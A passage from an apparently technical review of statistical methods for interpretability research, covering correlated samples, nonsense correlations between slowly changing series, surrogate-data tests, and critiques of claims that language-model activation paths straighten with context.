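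*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests industrial maintenance advice with about 45 questions generated from each underlying rule. Scores on questions from the same rule had an average correlation of 0.896, so the whole test gave only as much information as about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error at 75 per cent accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. When the researchers counted rules instead of questions, none of the four closest comparisons between top models was statistically significant.

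*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, reports that its own statistics treated related responses as independent. Its 8,830 responses to 350 prompts were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, so its published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. Every main effect kept its direction in a test that treated each prompt as one sample. The correction can also be smaller. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), resampling groups of related comparisons widened intervals by 11 to 27 per cent and left the ranking of models unchanged.

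Measurements can also overlap. King relates a model's uncertainty to curvature averaged over three successive angles, so the averages for neighbouring tokens share two of their three angles. King also runs an experiment that perturbs activations, and resamples tokens to get its confidence intervals. These intervals are too narrow if tokens in the same passage respond alike. The intervals for the main correlation come from ten splits of the data, and are too narrow for the same reason if tokens from one passage fall in different splits.

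The correlation itself can probably be distinguished from zero. It peaks at about 0.15, and the standard error of a small correlation is about 1/√n_eff, so roughly 170 independent samples would be enough, and one of King's two datasets has 5,815 sentences. Small differences between layers are less certain.

Sometimes samples can be grouped in more than one way at once. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) tests language models that read another model's activations, using 20 secret words with 300 samples each. The same prompts recur for every word, so samples can be grouped by word or by prompt. The researchers therefore resample words alone in one check, and words and prompts together in another.

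If a claim is about models in general, adding more text doesn't make up for testing too few models. Xiang trained each type of model with three random seeds. Even if all three seeds give an effect in the same direction, a one-sided sign test gives p = (1/2)³ = 0.125, no matter how many documents each model processes.

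## Testing whether two slowly changing series are related

Researchers who follow activations along a text often want to know whether the activations change together with something else, such as the model's surprisal, the boundaries between events in a story or the time people take to read each word. Correlating the two series can mislead, because series that change slowly often correlate strongly even when they are unrelated.

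### Nonsense correlations

The statistician Udny Yule described this problem in 1926 and called the results "nonsense correlations". Harris recounts Yule's example in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (2020). Mortality rates correlated with the share of marriages that the Church of England conducted because both were falling, for separate reasons.

The same thing can easily happen along a text. Suppose the similarity between activations 20 tokens apart rises steadily by 0.26 over 1,000 tokens, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.05. Suppose surprisal falls steadily by 2 units over the same tokens, with independent noise of standard deviation 2.8. The trend then makes up 69 per cent of the variance of similarity and 4 per cent of the variance of surprisal. Only the trends are related, so the expected correlation is

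−√(0.69 × 0.04) = −0.17

The usual standard error for 1,000 independent pairs is about 0.03, so this correlation appears to be more than five standard errors from zero. A researcher might conclude that activations stabilize when the text becomes predictable, although the two series are related only in that both change with position.

Series can also drift without a consistent trend. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus an independent random step. The correlation between two long, independent random walks is zero on average, but its standard deviation is about 0.49, roughly the same as for five independent pairs of values. Making the walks longer does not reduce this standard deviation. For walks of 500 steps, the usual test would find a significant correlation in about nine out of ten pairs.

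Other measures of association have the same problem. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) examines distance correlation, which can detect relationships of any shape. For two independent random walks, distance correlation stays spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 as the walks get longer, instead of approaching zero. A companion paper, *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026), covers rank correlations.

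More data does help if both series are stationary and their autocorrelation dies away. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation of two AR(1)* (2023) considers series in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus noise. In large samples, the correlation between two independent series of this kind is approximately normal around zero. Its variance is about

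(1/n) × (1 + r₁r₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two autocorrelations at lag 1. If both are 0.9, then 1,000 tokens are worth about 105 independent pairs. If either is zero, the usual standard error is correct.

Having many predictors makes nonsense correlations more likely. Harris simulated ten neurons whose firing rates drifted slowly over 200 trials, and an unrelated behavioural variable. A regression on the ten firing rates predicted the behaviour significantly in all 1,000 simulations. An activation has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so it offers far more opportunities for a chance match.

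Harris therefore defines a correlation between two series as a relationship that holds consistently when the whole experiment is repeated, not one that holds across the time points of a single session. For language models, the natural equivalent of a session is a document.

### Shifts, blocks and phases

To find out how large a correlation can arise by chance, researchers change one series so that it no longer lines up with the other, then recompute the correlation. They can change the series in several ways, which preserve different properties of the original series.

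| Change to one series | What it keeps | Does it keep a trend? |
|---|---|---|
| Circular shift: move the series along and wrap the end round to the start | All values, nearly all of their order | No |
| Block permutation: cut the series into blocks and shuffle them | All values, order inside blocks | No |
| Phase randomisation: randomise the timing of the waves that make up the series | Autocorrelation | No |
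| Amplitude-adjusted phase randomisation | All values, autocorrelation approximately | No |
| Truncated phase randomisation: randomise only the faster waves | Autocorrelation, slow changes | Yes |
| Replacement with another document's series | Everything that documents have in common | Yes, if documents share it |

*False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) explains the reasoning behind circular shifts with two neurons. If they fire at the same moment only by chance, they are just as likely to do so after a shift. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) tries every possible shift of a series of length L and calculates

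p = (1 + number of nonzero shifts with a correlation at least as strong as the original) / L

The circular-shift test is valid only if shifting a series leaves its statistical properties unchanged, which is false for a series with a trend. If both series are straight rising lines, shifting one by a fraction u of its length gives a correlation of 1 − 6u(1 − u), which is 1 for no shift and −0.5 for a shift of half the length. Every shift weakens the correlation, so the test gives the lowest possible p-value, 0.001 for 1,000 tokens. In the noisy example of similarity and surprisal, p would typically be 0.02 or 0.03.

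Shifting an autocorrelated series by only a few steps hardly changes it, so *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) excludes shifts of fewer than 30 steps. It also regresses other variables out of both series and shifts the residuals. In one application, shifting the residuals gave p = 0.0175, about three times the value from shifting the raw series. In a study of activations, the variables to regress out would include position and word frequency.

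A linear shift avoids wrapping the end of a series round to its start. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) proposes comparing the middle stretch of one series with stretches of the other, shifted by up to N steps either way. The result is significant at level α only if the unshifted comparison ranks among the best α(N + 1) of the 2N + 1 comparisons. With N = 19 and α = 0.05, it must be the best of all 39. The false positive rate cannot exceed α if the shifted series is stationary, even if the other is not. In Harris's simulations, the test gave false positives in under 3 per cent of cases and detected a real relationship in 89 to 100 per cent.

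This could suit a test of event boundaries. In excerpts that start at random points in long documents, the boundaries are close to stationary, but activations still change with the number of tokens the model has read. The researcher should therefore shift the boundaries and leave the activations in place.

*Independence Testing for Temporal Data* (2019) uses block permutation to test for relationships between brain signals. This method loses any trend for the same reason as the block bootstrap in the previous section.

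Phase randomisation relies on the fact that any series is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, which sets where the wave starts. Guarín López, Orozco Gutierrez and Delgado Trejos (2010), in *A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series*, describe the steps:

1. Compute the Fourier transform, which gives the amplitude and phase of each wave.
2. Add a random angle to each phase and leave the amplitudes unchanged.
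3. Transform back.

The amplitudes determine the autocorrelation, so the surrogate keeps it. But the surrogate's values tend towards a normal distribution, so a surrogate of a surprisal series lacks the original's occasional large spikes. Amplitude-adjusted surrogates correct this. To make one, the researcher replaces the original values with normally distributed ones in the same rank order, randomises the phases, and then rearranges the original values to match the rank order of the result.

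To test for a relationship between two series, researchers should randomise the phases of only one. Adding the same angles to both would preserve the correlation between them.

The Fourier transform also treats a series as a loop. If similarity starts at 0.71 and ends at 0.97, the jump back to the start adds fast waves that do not describe the series. Guarín López and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to append a mirror image of the series before transforming it.

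### Why a trend alone can reject the null

Standard phase surrogates are stationary, so they have the nonstationarity problem described in the first section. If a researcher randomises the phases of one of two straight lines, the correlation between them averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.45, and it never reaches the original 1. In the noisy example, the standard deviation is about 0.08, so the correlation of −0.17 is two standard deviations from zero instead of five. This is better, but it still looks like evidence of a relationship.

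Nonstationarity can have this effect even when it is hard to see. *The power of surrogate data testing with respect to non-stationarity* simulates a linear process that oscillates about once every ten steps. Slowly varying the size of the oscillations by 30 per cent was enough to make a test for nonlinearity clearly reject its null hypothesis, although the change was hardly visible in a plot and left the frequency content the same. Varying the period by 15 per cent had the same effect.

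Truncated surrogates preserve the trend by keeping the phases of the slowest waves. Guarín López and colleagues combined this method with amplitude adjustment and tested it on a linear process with a slowly changing period. Standard amplitude-adjusted surrogates led to a false rejection of the null hypothesis, but theirs did not. The researcher has to choose how many phases to keep. Keeping too few loses the trend, while keeping too many makes the surrogates almost identical to the data, so the test misses real effects. The test also cannot detect a relationship that lies entirely in the slow waves.

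Researchers can instead remove slow changes from both series before correlating them. Differencing does this by replacing each value with its change from the previous token. It turns a straight trend into a constant and a random walk into independent steps, so nonsense correlations from either source disappear. But a genuine slow relationship can disappear too. Suppose two series share a component with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99 between successive tokens, and each adds its own noise, which has variance 1 and is independent from token to token. The two series have a correlation of 0.5. After differencing, the shared component has a variance of 0.02 and the noise has a variance of 2, so the correlation falls to about 0.01.

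Subtracting a fitted curve keeps more of the slow variation, but it works only if the curve has the right shape. Subtracting a straight line from a random walk, for example, leaves some drift. In Harris's simulations, methods based on detrending, circular shifts, phase randomisation or cross-validation gave false positive rates of up to 100 per cent. With many texts, researchers can instead subtract the mean across texts at each position, which removes the trend the texts share but not each text's own drift.

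### Pairing a text with another text's series

A better null keeps both series intact and pairs the activations from one document with the surprisal from another. In the noisy example, mismatched pairs also have an expected correlation of −0.17, because similarity rises and surprisal falls in every text. Real pairs are no more strongly correlated than mismatched ones, so the test correctly finds no relationship beyond the common trend.

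Harris calls this session permutation and found that it did not produce excess false positives. It needs at least five sessions to reach significance, since five can be rearranged in 120 ways, but studies of language models usually have hundreds of documents to use as sessions. The researcher should cut the documents to equal length, compute one correlation per document, and average the correlations before comparing real pairs with mismatched ones.

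*Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) also recommends mismatched pairs. The study reconstructed features of speech from the brain recordings of 121 people listening to a story. One of the highest correlations was for the loudness of the speech, filtered to a very narrow band of 1 to 1.1 cycles per second. This signal contains almost no information about the speech, but it is nearly a single wave, so a reconstruction only has to match its phase. Two waves of the same frequency with random phases have a correlation above 0.7 or below -0.7 half of the time. Smoothing similarity and surprisal over many tokens creates a similar problem, so a larger correlation after smoothing is not evidence of a closer relationship.

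If the collection mixes news articles with contracts, and both trends are steeper in contracts, real pairs will correlate more strongly than mismatched ones even when the two series are otherwise unrelated. Exchanging series only between documents of the same kind avoids this problem.

A common cause at individual tokens is harder to exclude. Frequent words tend to have low surprisal, and their activations may also be more alike because they start from the same embeddings. Pairing series from different texts removes this link, so the test will be positive even if word frequency is the only connection between the two series. Event boundaries have a similar problem because they often coincide with line breaks, whose tokens may have unusual activations. Researchers can add word frequency and token type to the regression, or compare boundaries with line breaks that do not mark a new event.

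Researchers can also randomise the boundaries. They could join excerpts on different subjects at random positions and measure how activations change at the joins. They would then repeat the calculation for many other sets of positions drawn by the same random procedure, and compare those results with the result for the real joins. Harris calls this the pseudosession method, and it is the only one of the ten methods tested that can establish causation. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* explains that it works with any measure of association, even if both series drift.

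### How a model without language beat GPT2-XL

Studies that predict brain recordings from a language model's activations show how much autocorrelation can distort a result. A 2021 study reported that GPT2-XL predicted all of the explainable variance in one set of recordings. Some researchers took such results as evidence that brains and language models work in similar ways. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the 2021 study's three datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*

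They concentrated on brain scans from two experiments, with 96 and 72 short passages, in which people read three or four sentences per passage and each sentence had one scan. Earlier studies had split the sentences at random into training and test data, so a test sentence usually had neighbours from the same passage in the training data. Scans taken a few seconds apart are similar for many reasons unrelated to language.

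To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contained no words. It gave each passage its own features, which were similar for nearby sentences in the passage and unrelated between passages. If sentence 3 was in the test data and sentences 2 and 4 were in the training data, the model could predict the scan for sentence 3 by blending the scans for sentences 2 and 4.

With random splits, this model outperformed GPT2-XL in both experiments and accounted for 82 and 63 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. When the researchers kept whole passages together (contiguous splits), the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers reversed. The middle layers now predicted best, whereas the early and late layers had done so with random splits. Across layers, scores from the two kinds of split had correlations of −0.93 and −0.76. Random splits had therefore inflated the scores and also supported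 the wrong conclusion about which layers resemble the brain.

The effect varied between datasets. In recordings from electrodes on the brain, made while people read single eight-word sentences, the model without words did 92 per cent as well as GPT2-XL with random splits. But the two kinds of split gave similar layer profiles, with a correlation of 0.62. For brain scans taken every two seconds during spoken stories, the model without words explained more than 100 times as much variance as GPT2-XL. With contiguous splits, GPT2-XL did no better on these scans than predicting the average.

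Contiguous splits do not remove trends that all passages share. An untrained GPT2-XL also predicted the scans for held-out passages. Earlier work had taken this as a sign that the transformer architecture itself is brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and position in the passage accounted for 98 and 100 per cent of what the untrained network explained.

Sentence length and word position can both be recovered from a model with random weights. The activation function in the first layer gives every token a positive average component, as described in the earlier section on untrained models. The researchers added up the activations of all the tokens in a sentence, so this component grew with sentence length. Position could be recovered because the random position vectors were the same for every passage. In the electrode recordings, the untrained network explained nothing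 significant beyond word position.

Simple features (sentence length, sentence position and word vectors that ignore context) also accounted for 81 and 90 per cent of the variance that the trained GPT2-XL explained in the two passage experiments. GPT2-XL explained only 3 to 4 per cent of the total variance. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that complex features might account for more in larger datasets. They also note that sentences in one passage are related in meaning, so some of what their wordless model predicts may not be noise.

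Studies of activations that train a model to predict surprisal or reading times should therefore test it on whole documents it has not seen. They should then compare its score with that of a model that uses only position and other simple features.

### Nine controls for films, stories and podcasts

A more recent study uses contiguous blocks and many more controls. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, predicts recordings of people watching films or listening to stories and a podcast. The activations come from eight small models, from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B. Each result competes with the strongest available control from nine families:

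- simple features of the speech and text
- random features of the same dimension
- random features with matched autocorrelation
- circular shifts
- activations from a model whose context restarts at each sentence
- activations from reversed context
- exchanged layer labels
- shuffled tokens
- shuffled blocks within a story

Of 432 combinations of dataset, model, layer and linguistic quantity, 67 beat their controls: 38 of 144 for films, 29 of 144 for the podcast and none of 144 for stories. Just under half of the raw scores (5,541 of 11,232) were above zero, about what random scatter around zero would give, although Jia describes positive predictions as widespread before the comparison with controls. Averaged over participants, the correlation between predicted and real recordings was at most 0.006, and all three confidence intervals included zero.

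On average, the language models scored below the strongest control by 0.067 for films, 0.063 for stories and 0.044 for the podcast. These gaps make the models look weaker than they are, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. If the real model and nine independent controls were equally good, the model would come first only one time in ten, so 67 successes out of 432 (16 per cent) are weak evidence of a real advantage.

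Comparisons with one control family at a time avoid this bias. Jia reports five. The average advantage of the real activations was zero or negative in four of them, including the comparison with random features with matched autocorrelation. Against circular shifts, it was positive but tiny, at 0.002. A study that used only circular shifts could have reported an advantage that the other controls do not support. Jia's analysis recovered strong artificial signals planted in the data, so it could find a large effect, but it might still miss a weak one.

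### Layers as a series

The same problem arises when researchers compare layers, because many properties of activations change steadily with depth. Cagnetta and Acevedo summed the autocorrelation over lags in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers and compared the sum with the average persistence of SAE features. The correlation across layers was 0.86 and rose to 0.94 when they subtracted the sequence means. They present this as evidence that persistent features explain the autocorrelation.

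However, both quantities rise with depth. The partial correlation shows how much of their relationship remains after removing a linear effect of depth:

(r_pa − r_pd r_ad) / √((1 − r_pd²)(1 − r_ad²))

Here r_pa is the correlation between persistence and autocorrelation, and r_pd and r_ad are their correlations with depth. The published r_pa is 0.86. If r_pd and r_ad were both 0.93, the partial correlation would be about zero. If they were both 0.80, it would be 0.61. The published value is therefore compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one after controlling for depth.

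The paper's appendices do not settle this. They cover the effects of feature frequency, clipping and short gaps in a feature's activity, but include no analysis that removes the trend with depth, compares changes between neighbouring layers or calculates a partial correlation. The activation shuffle described earlier also does not show that persistence and autocorrelation are related across layers for any reason other than depth.

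The increase to 0.94 adds little evidence. Without the sequence means, the summed autocorrelation levels off around the middle of the network, and persistence also rises most steeply in the first half. Two curves with the same simple shape will correlate strongly, whatever their causes. Removing a straight line would leave the shared bend, so a researcher should also correlate the 25 changes from one layer to the next. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so the 26 layers provide fewer than 26 independent samples.

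Results from other models add little evidence, because both quantities rise with depth in all five models that Cagnetta and Acevedo tested. The results are also less consistent. On the Pile, subtracting the sequence means raised the correlation with average persistence from 0.71 to 0.83 in Llama 3 8B but lowered it from 0.60 to 0.54 in Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma 2 9B, the correlation with median persistence was 0.93 before subtraction and 0.78 after.

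Tests within a single layer avoid the trend with depth. For this reason, the experiment in which Cagnetta and Acevedo removed persistent features from the activations is better evidence, despite the limitations described earlier. They could also test within each layer whether texts with more persistent features have higher autocorrelation. The 500 texts per layer would provide far more independent samples than the 26 layers do.

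## Testing the claim that activation paths straighten with context

Several studies report that the path a model's activations trace from token to token bends less when the model has useful context. They measure bending as curvature, the angle between successive steps of the path. Unlike cosine similarity, curvature is unaffected by an offset that all tokens share. But its chance level is easy to get wrong, and it can fall even when the path has no consistent overall direction.

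### Why unrelated points give 120 degrees

Each step is the difference between neighbouring activations, v(t) = x(t + 1) − x(t), and the curvature is

θ(t) = arccos [ v(t) · v(t + 1) / (|v(t)| |v(t + 1)|) ]

The angle is 0 degrees if the path continues straight and 180 degrees if it reverses direction. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves every step unchanged.

The chance level for the angle between successive steps is about 120 degrees, rather than the 90 degrees expected for random vectors in many dimensions, because successive steps share a point. Suppose a, b and c are unrelated activations, each of length 1. The steps are b − a and c − b. Since the activations are nearly at right angles to each other, every term in the steps' dot product is close to zero except −b · b, which is −1. Each step has a squared length of about 2, so the cosine is about −1/2 and the angle is about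 120 degrees. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, simulated 8,408 paths between random points and found an average of 119.99 degrees.

The chance level is 90 degrees when the steps are independent. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano, 2025) follows single tokens from layer to layer and compares their turning angles with those of paths built from random steps. This baseline suits layers because each layer adds a step to the residual stream, but there is no such running sum across tokens.

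When a line fitted to activations is compared with the next step, the chance level must account for any point they share. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026) fits a line to the activations of three successive words and compares its direction with the step to the next word. In a middle layer of GPT-2, the absolute cosine averaged 0.44, which the paper describes as well above the 0.029 expected for random vectors. But the line's direction depends only on its first and third points, and the next step starts from the third, so unrelated activations would give a cosine of −0.5, or 0.5 in absolute value. When the line is compared with the following step, which shares no point with it, the measured value falls to 0.10. For lines through five words, unrelated activations would give 0.45 for the next step, and the measured value was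 0.39. Most of the apparent continuity in that layer therefore comes from the shared point. The paper's main finding, that departures from the fitted line help predict how long people take to read a word, does not depend on this comparison.

### How similarity between neighbours lowers the angle

If the steps have similar lengths, curvature depends on the autocorrelation at just two lags:

cos θ ≈ −1/2 + (c(1) − c(2)) / (2(1 − c(1)))

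The angle falls below 120 degrees whenever activations are more alike at lag 1 than at lag 2. If the autocorrelation decays geometrically, with c(1) = r and c(2) = r², the formula becomes cos θ = (r − 1)/2. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech* for a process where each value keeps a fraction r of the previous one and adds noise. The angle is about 110 degrees for r = 0.3, 102 for r = 0.6 and 93 for r = 0.9. Such a process has no tendency to keep moving in one direction, and for positive r its angle stays between 90 and 120 degrees. An average below 90 would be much better evidence of a path that can be extrapolated.

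Measurement noise distorts angles in brain scans, so Xu and colleagues estimated r instead and converted it to an angle. In one person listening to a story, the angle was 96 degrees in the auditory cortex and 93 in the prefrontal cortex. Because they calculated the angle from r, the smaller angle is equivalent to a slower-changing signal in the prefrontal cortex.

Curvature can also fall because the token-specific part of each activation shrinks. Suppose half of the variance comes from a slow component with r = 0.9 and half from unrelated token-specific vectors. Then c(1) is 0.45, c(2) is 0.405, and the angle is 117 degrees. If the slow component's share grows to 90 per cent, the angle falls to 107 degrees, although the slow component's path is no straighter than before.

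### Straightening across layers

Drawing on vision research, Hosseini and Fedorenko proposed that a model trained to predict the next word learns to arrange its activations along straighter paths, because it can then extrapolate to the next activation. They tested this on GPT-2 XL with 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words. Average curvature fell from about 120 degrees to about 110 by the middle layers. If autocorrelation decays geometrically, a value of about 0.3 between neighbouring activations would be enough to produce an angle of 110 degrees.

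An untrained GPT-2 XL showed no systematic change across layers. The same difference between trained and untrained models appeared in Pythia, OPT and the recurrent network RWKV. Larger models straightened the path more. A small GPT-2 trained on a million words hardly straightened it, while one trained on 100 million clearly did. The researchers also gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of a sentence and had it generate the next seven. Its continuations followed straighter paths than the human-written ones, even when it sampled among likely tokens instead of always choosing the most likely one.

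Together these results are good evidence that training lowers curvature. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in WavLM, a speech model, where curvature fell by about 40 degrees across the layers of the trained model but not the untrained one. The fall was smaller for reversed speech, smaller again for speech with scrambled phases, and smallest for white noise.

Part of the fall in GPT-2 may come from the first token, because training makes its activation many times longer than the others. The first step of the path then lies almost entirely along that activation, and the next step is unrelated to it, so the first angle is close to 90 degrees instead of 120. Hosseini and Fedorenko average over all the angles in a sentence, so the average for a ten-token sentence, which has eight angles, would drop by almost 4 degrees. But the first token cannot be the whole explanation, because King analysed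 only tokens after the sixth, using angles that exclude the first token, and still found the lowest curvature in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL.

Hosseini and Fedorenko themselves suggest another explanation, that learning to predict language may lead a model to carry slowly changing information, which would straighten the path as a side effect. They propose testing this by training models on artificial data in which the useful context is sometimes long and sometimes short. If the path straightened only when the useful context was long, slowly changing information would be the better explanation.

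These comparisons are between layers, so they don't show that the path straightens as a text goes on. The prose experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, described in the first section, doesn't show it either. Straightening peaked in layers 15 to 25 of Gemma 2 27B, but the shuffled passages were as long as the originals, so the result concerns token order rather than the amount of context. A direct test in prose would compare early and late positions and balance them for punctuation, because *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) reports that the path straightens briefly at the last word of a sentence.

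### Random walks on a grid of words

Hosseini and colleagues varied the amount of context in an experiment with artificial text. They placed 36 common words at random on a 6 × 6 grid and generated text by repeatedly moving to a random neighbouring word. A model can predict this text well only if it infers which words are neighbours.

They then measured curvature over five-word test walks plus the two words before each walk. No four-word sequence from a test walk had occurred in its context. Early test walks lay between positions 5 and 64, and late ones lay in the last 64 positions of a context of up to 1,024 tokens. Each condition had 200 sequences.

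Late in the context, Gemma scored neighbouring words clearly higher than other words, which it had not done early on. Late paths were also straighter than early ones in layers 15 to 25, relative to the first layer. The early and late averages differed by 0.75 standard deviations. If both groups are normally distributed, a randomly chosen late walk would be straighter than a randomly chosen early one about 70 per cent of the time.

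In a third condition, the late test walk had already appeared once near the start. This made almost no difference to curvature (an effect size of 0.007, with a margin of error of about 0.2), so copying a walk the model has already seen does not explain why the late paths are straighter.

A harder version used a hidden 4 × 4 grid. Each position had four words of related meaning, and the text showed one of them at random. Paths late in the context were again straighter, with an effect size of 1.16. The researchers also chose certain pairs of words from neighbouring positions and never placed them next to each other in the context. The path still straightened when a test walk used those pairs, with an effect size of 0.6, so memorised word pairs cannot explain the result.

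Three further measures agreed, but one, Menger curvature, adds little. When steps are scaled to length 1, it equals 2 sin(θ/2), so it depends on the same angle but gives less weight to differences among sharp reversals. The other two showed that late activations occupied fewer dimensions and spread out more along a single direction.

### Position, repetition or learned neighbours?

Late walks differ from early ones in what the model has learned about the grid, but they also occupy later positions and use far more familiar words. In a walk of 1,024 tokens, each word occurs about 28 times on average, compared with fewer than twice in the first 64 tokens. The condition with a repeated test walk does not control for this familiarity, because all 36 words are equally familiar in both late conditions. The study does not include a late walk that lacks a structure to learn.

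The simplest position effect, averaging over earlier tokens, favours Hosseini and colleagues' claim because it can explain rising similarity but not straightening. In a network that only averages over earlier tokens, successive steps are at right angles on average, so curvature is 90 degrees at every position. If the network also adds each token's own vector, the path bends more as the text goes on, because the average moves less with each new token. In the earlier example with g² = 10,000, similarity rises along the text, but so does curvature, from 97 degrees at position 40 to 119 at position 400.

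Repetition is a more serious alternative explanation. To separate it from the others, researchers could run the same test walk at the same late position after three different contexts. The table shows whether the path after each context should be as straight as in the original late condition.

| What straightens the path | Unrelated prose, then a short walk | The same 36 words in random order | A long walk on a rearranged grid |
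|---|---|---|---|
| Late position | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated words | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expecting recent words to return | No | No | Yes |
| Knowing this grid's neighbours | No | No | No |

If the path is straight only in the original condition, the model's knowledge of this particular grid is the best explanation. Surprise would still need to be ruled out, because the test words are harder to predict after all three alternative contexts.

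Using the same test walks also controls for differences in how often walks reverse. A random walk on a 6 × 6 grid steps straight back to the previous word 30 per cent of the time. If each word always had the same activation, each reversal would give an angle of 180 degrees, so early and late walks with different numbers of reversals would differ in curvature even if the model had learned nothing. Measuring straightening relative to the first layer, as Hosseini and colleagues do, removes some of this difference but not necessarily all of it.

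The paper also reports that straightening correlates at 0.99 with the scores Gemma gives to neighbouring words, and at 0.87 with the gap between neighbours and other words. Each correlation is calculated from five averages, one for each context length from 64 to 1,024. In each case, both quantities rise with context length, which is enough to produce a high correlation. If the lengths double each time, for example, their logarithms and square roots correlate at 0.98. A better test would be to hold context length fixed and check whether the walks that Gemma predicts best are also the straightest.

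### Does a straighter walk help prediction?

Even if learned neighbours do straighten the path, the grid is an odd choice for testing extrapolation. Each move in a random walk depends only on the current position, so given the current word and its neighbours, the direction of the path so far doesn't help a model predict the next word.

A simpler explanation for the straightening is that the model learns to give neighbouring words similar activations. Suppose the activations for the 36 words start out unrelated. The path then turns 180 degrees at each reversal and 120 degrees at every other move, so the average turn is 0.3 × 180 + 0.7 × 120 = 138 degrees. Now suppose the model learns to arrange its activations like the grid. In the interior, the next move is equally likely to go forward, back, left or right, so the average turn is 90 degrees. Edges and corners raise the average over the whole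 grid to about 97 degrees. Learning the grid is therefore enough to straighten the path by about 41 degrees.

Hosseini and colleagues' plots support this account. As the context grows, the average activations in Gemma's middle and late layers reorganise, and those in the late layer come to resemble the grid most closely. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that context reshapes activations to reflect the text's structure, but weak evidence that the model uses straight paths to extrapolate.

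### Where straightening is inconsistent

The same study tested prompts made of question-and-answer examples, such as "Q: Latvia" followed by "A: Riga". It divided each example into the question, the fixed characters before the answer, and the answer itself.

In the country and capital prompts, the path through the fixed characters straightened steadily as examples accumulated, while the path through the answer did not change significantly. The path through the question became much less straight after the first example (an effect size of 2.18) and then stayed about the same. In a set of riddles, the path through the multiple-choice options straightened between the first and eighth examples, while the path through the answers became less straight. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different strategies to continue a sequence and to map a question to an answer.

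These results count against a general effect of position, which should straighten every part of a later example. They fit an effect of repetition fairly well, because the fixed characters are the same in every example and the grid walks reuse the same 36 words, while questions and answers mostly use new words. Repetition cannot explain the difference between natural and shuffled prose, since shuffling leaves the number of repetitions unchanged. Researchers could test the repetition explanation by replacing the fixed characters with different but equally predictable ones in each example.

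The drop in straightness after the first question may come from the start token, or from another activation near the beginning with a very large norm. If the measured path includes such an activation, the first question would look unusually straight for the same reason as the short sentences in GPT-2. Repeating the measurement with a few sentences of unrelated text before the first question would show whether this is the cause.

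### Curvature and uncertainty about the next token

If straight paths help a model predict, it should be less certain after a sharp bend. King tests this in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B by comparing recent curvature with the entropy of the next-token prediction. The correlation peaks at 0.15, so curvature accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variance in entropy. In Pythia, the relationship is weak at first and strengthens sharply after about 0.7 per cent of training, just as curvature begins to fall.

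King checks that curvature improves the prediction of entropy beyond word frequency, but does not control for position in the passage. Curvature and entropy may therefore be correlated partly because both change along the passage.

King tests for a causal link between curvature and entropy by nudging one activation at a time and recording how both change. Nudges in random directions produce no reliable relationship between the two. Nudges within the plane of the two most recent steps produce the strongest relationship, in which higher curvature accompanies higher entropy. King concludes that the model responds selectively to bending along its own path.

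This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because for a nudge of fixed length, the change in angle depends only on the part of the nudge that lies in the plane containing the angle. In GPT-2 XL, with 1,600 dimensions, that part is typically about 3.5 per cent of a random nudge's length. The rest of the nudge can change entropy without changing the angle, so it would hide a relationship between curvature and entropy even if curvature had the same effect in both cases. A fairer control would stay within the plane and move the activation forward along the latest step, which leaves the angle unchanged. If that changed entropy as much as bending the path did, the effect would not be specific to curvature.

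The consistent sign of the effect within the plane is still unexplained. Straightening the path within the plane means adding some of the previous token's activation, subtracting some of the one before it, and adjusting the current one. The change in entropy could come from this mixture of content rather than from the change in angle.

King also trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature in two middle layers. Their activation paths became straighter, and the entropy of their predictions fell slightly. Rewarding curvature raised entropy on two of three datasets. This is the most direct evidence that curvature and entropy are connected, although King measured entropy only on sentences where training had changed curvature in the intended direction. The penalized models were more confident, but their prediction loss was similar, so the experiment does not show that straighter paths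 improve prediction.

### Garden-path sentences and shuffled steps

"The horse raced past the barn fell" is a garden-path sentence because readers take "raced" as the main verb and have to reinterpret the sentence at "fell". If a change of interpretation bends the activation path, the bend should be visible in this sentence.

Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, looked for such bends in RoBERTa, a model whose tokens can attend in both directions. They reran the model after each added word and followed the activation of one token at the start of the input, so their path shows how that token's activation changes as the sentence grows, not how activations differ between positions. A classifier trained on the steps of these paths distinguished garden-path sentences from unambiguous versions with 98.5 per cent accuracy, and with 99.8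 per cent on a second dataset. When the researchers shuffled the steps within each path and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell to about 56 per cent, close to chance.

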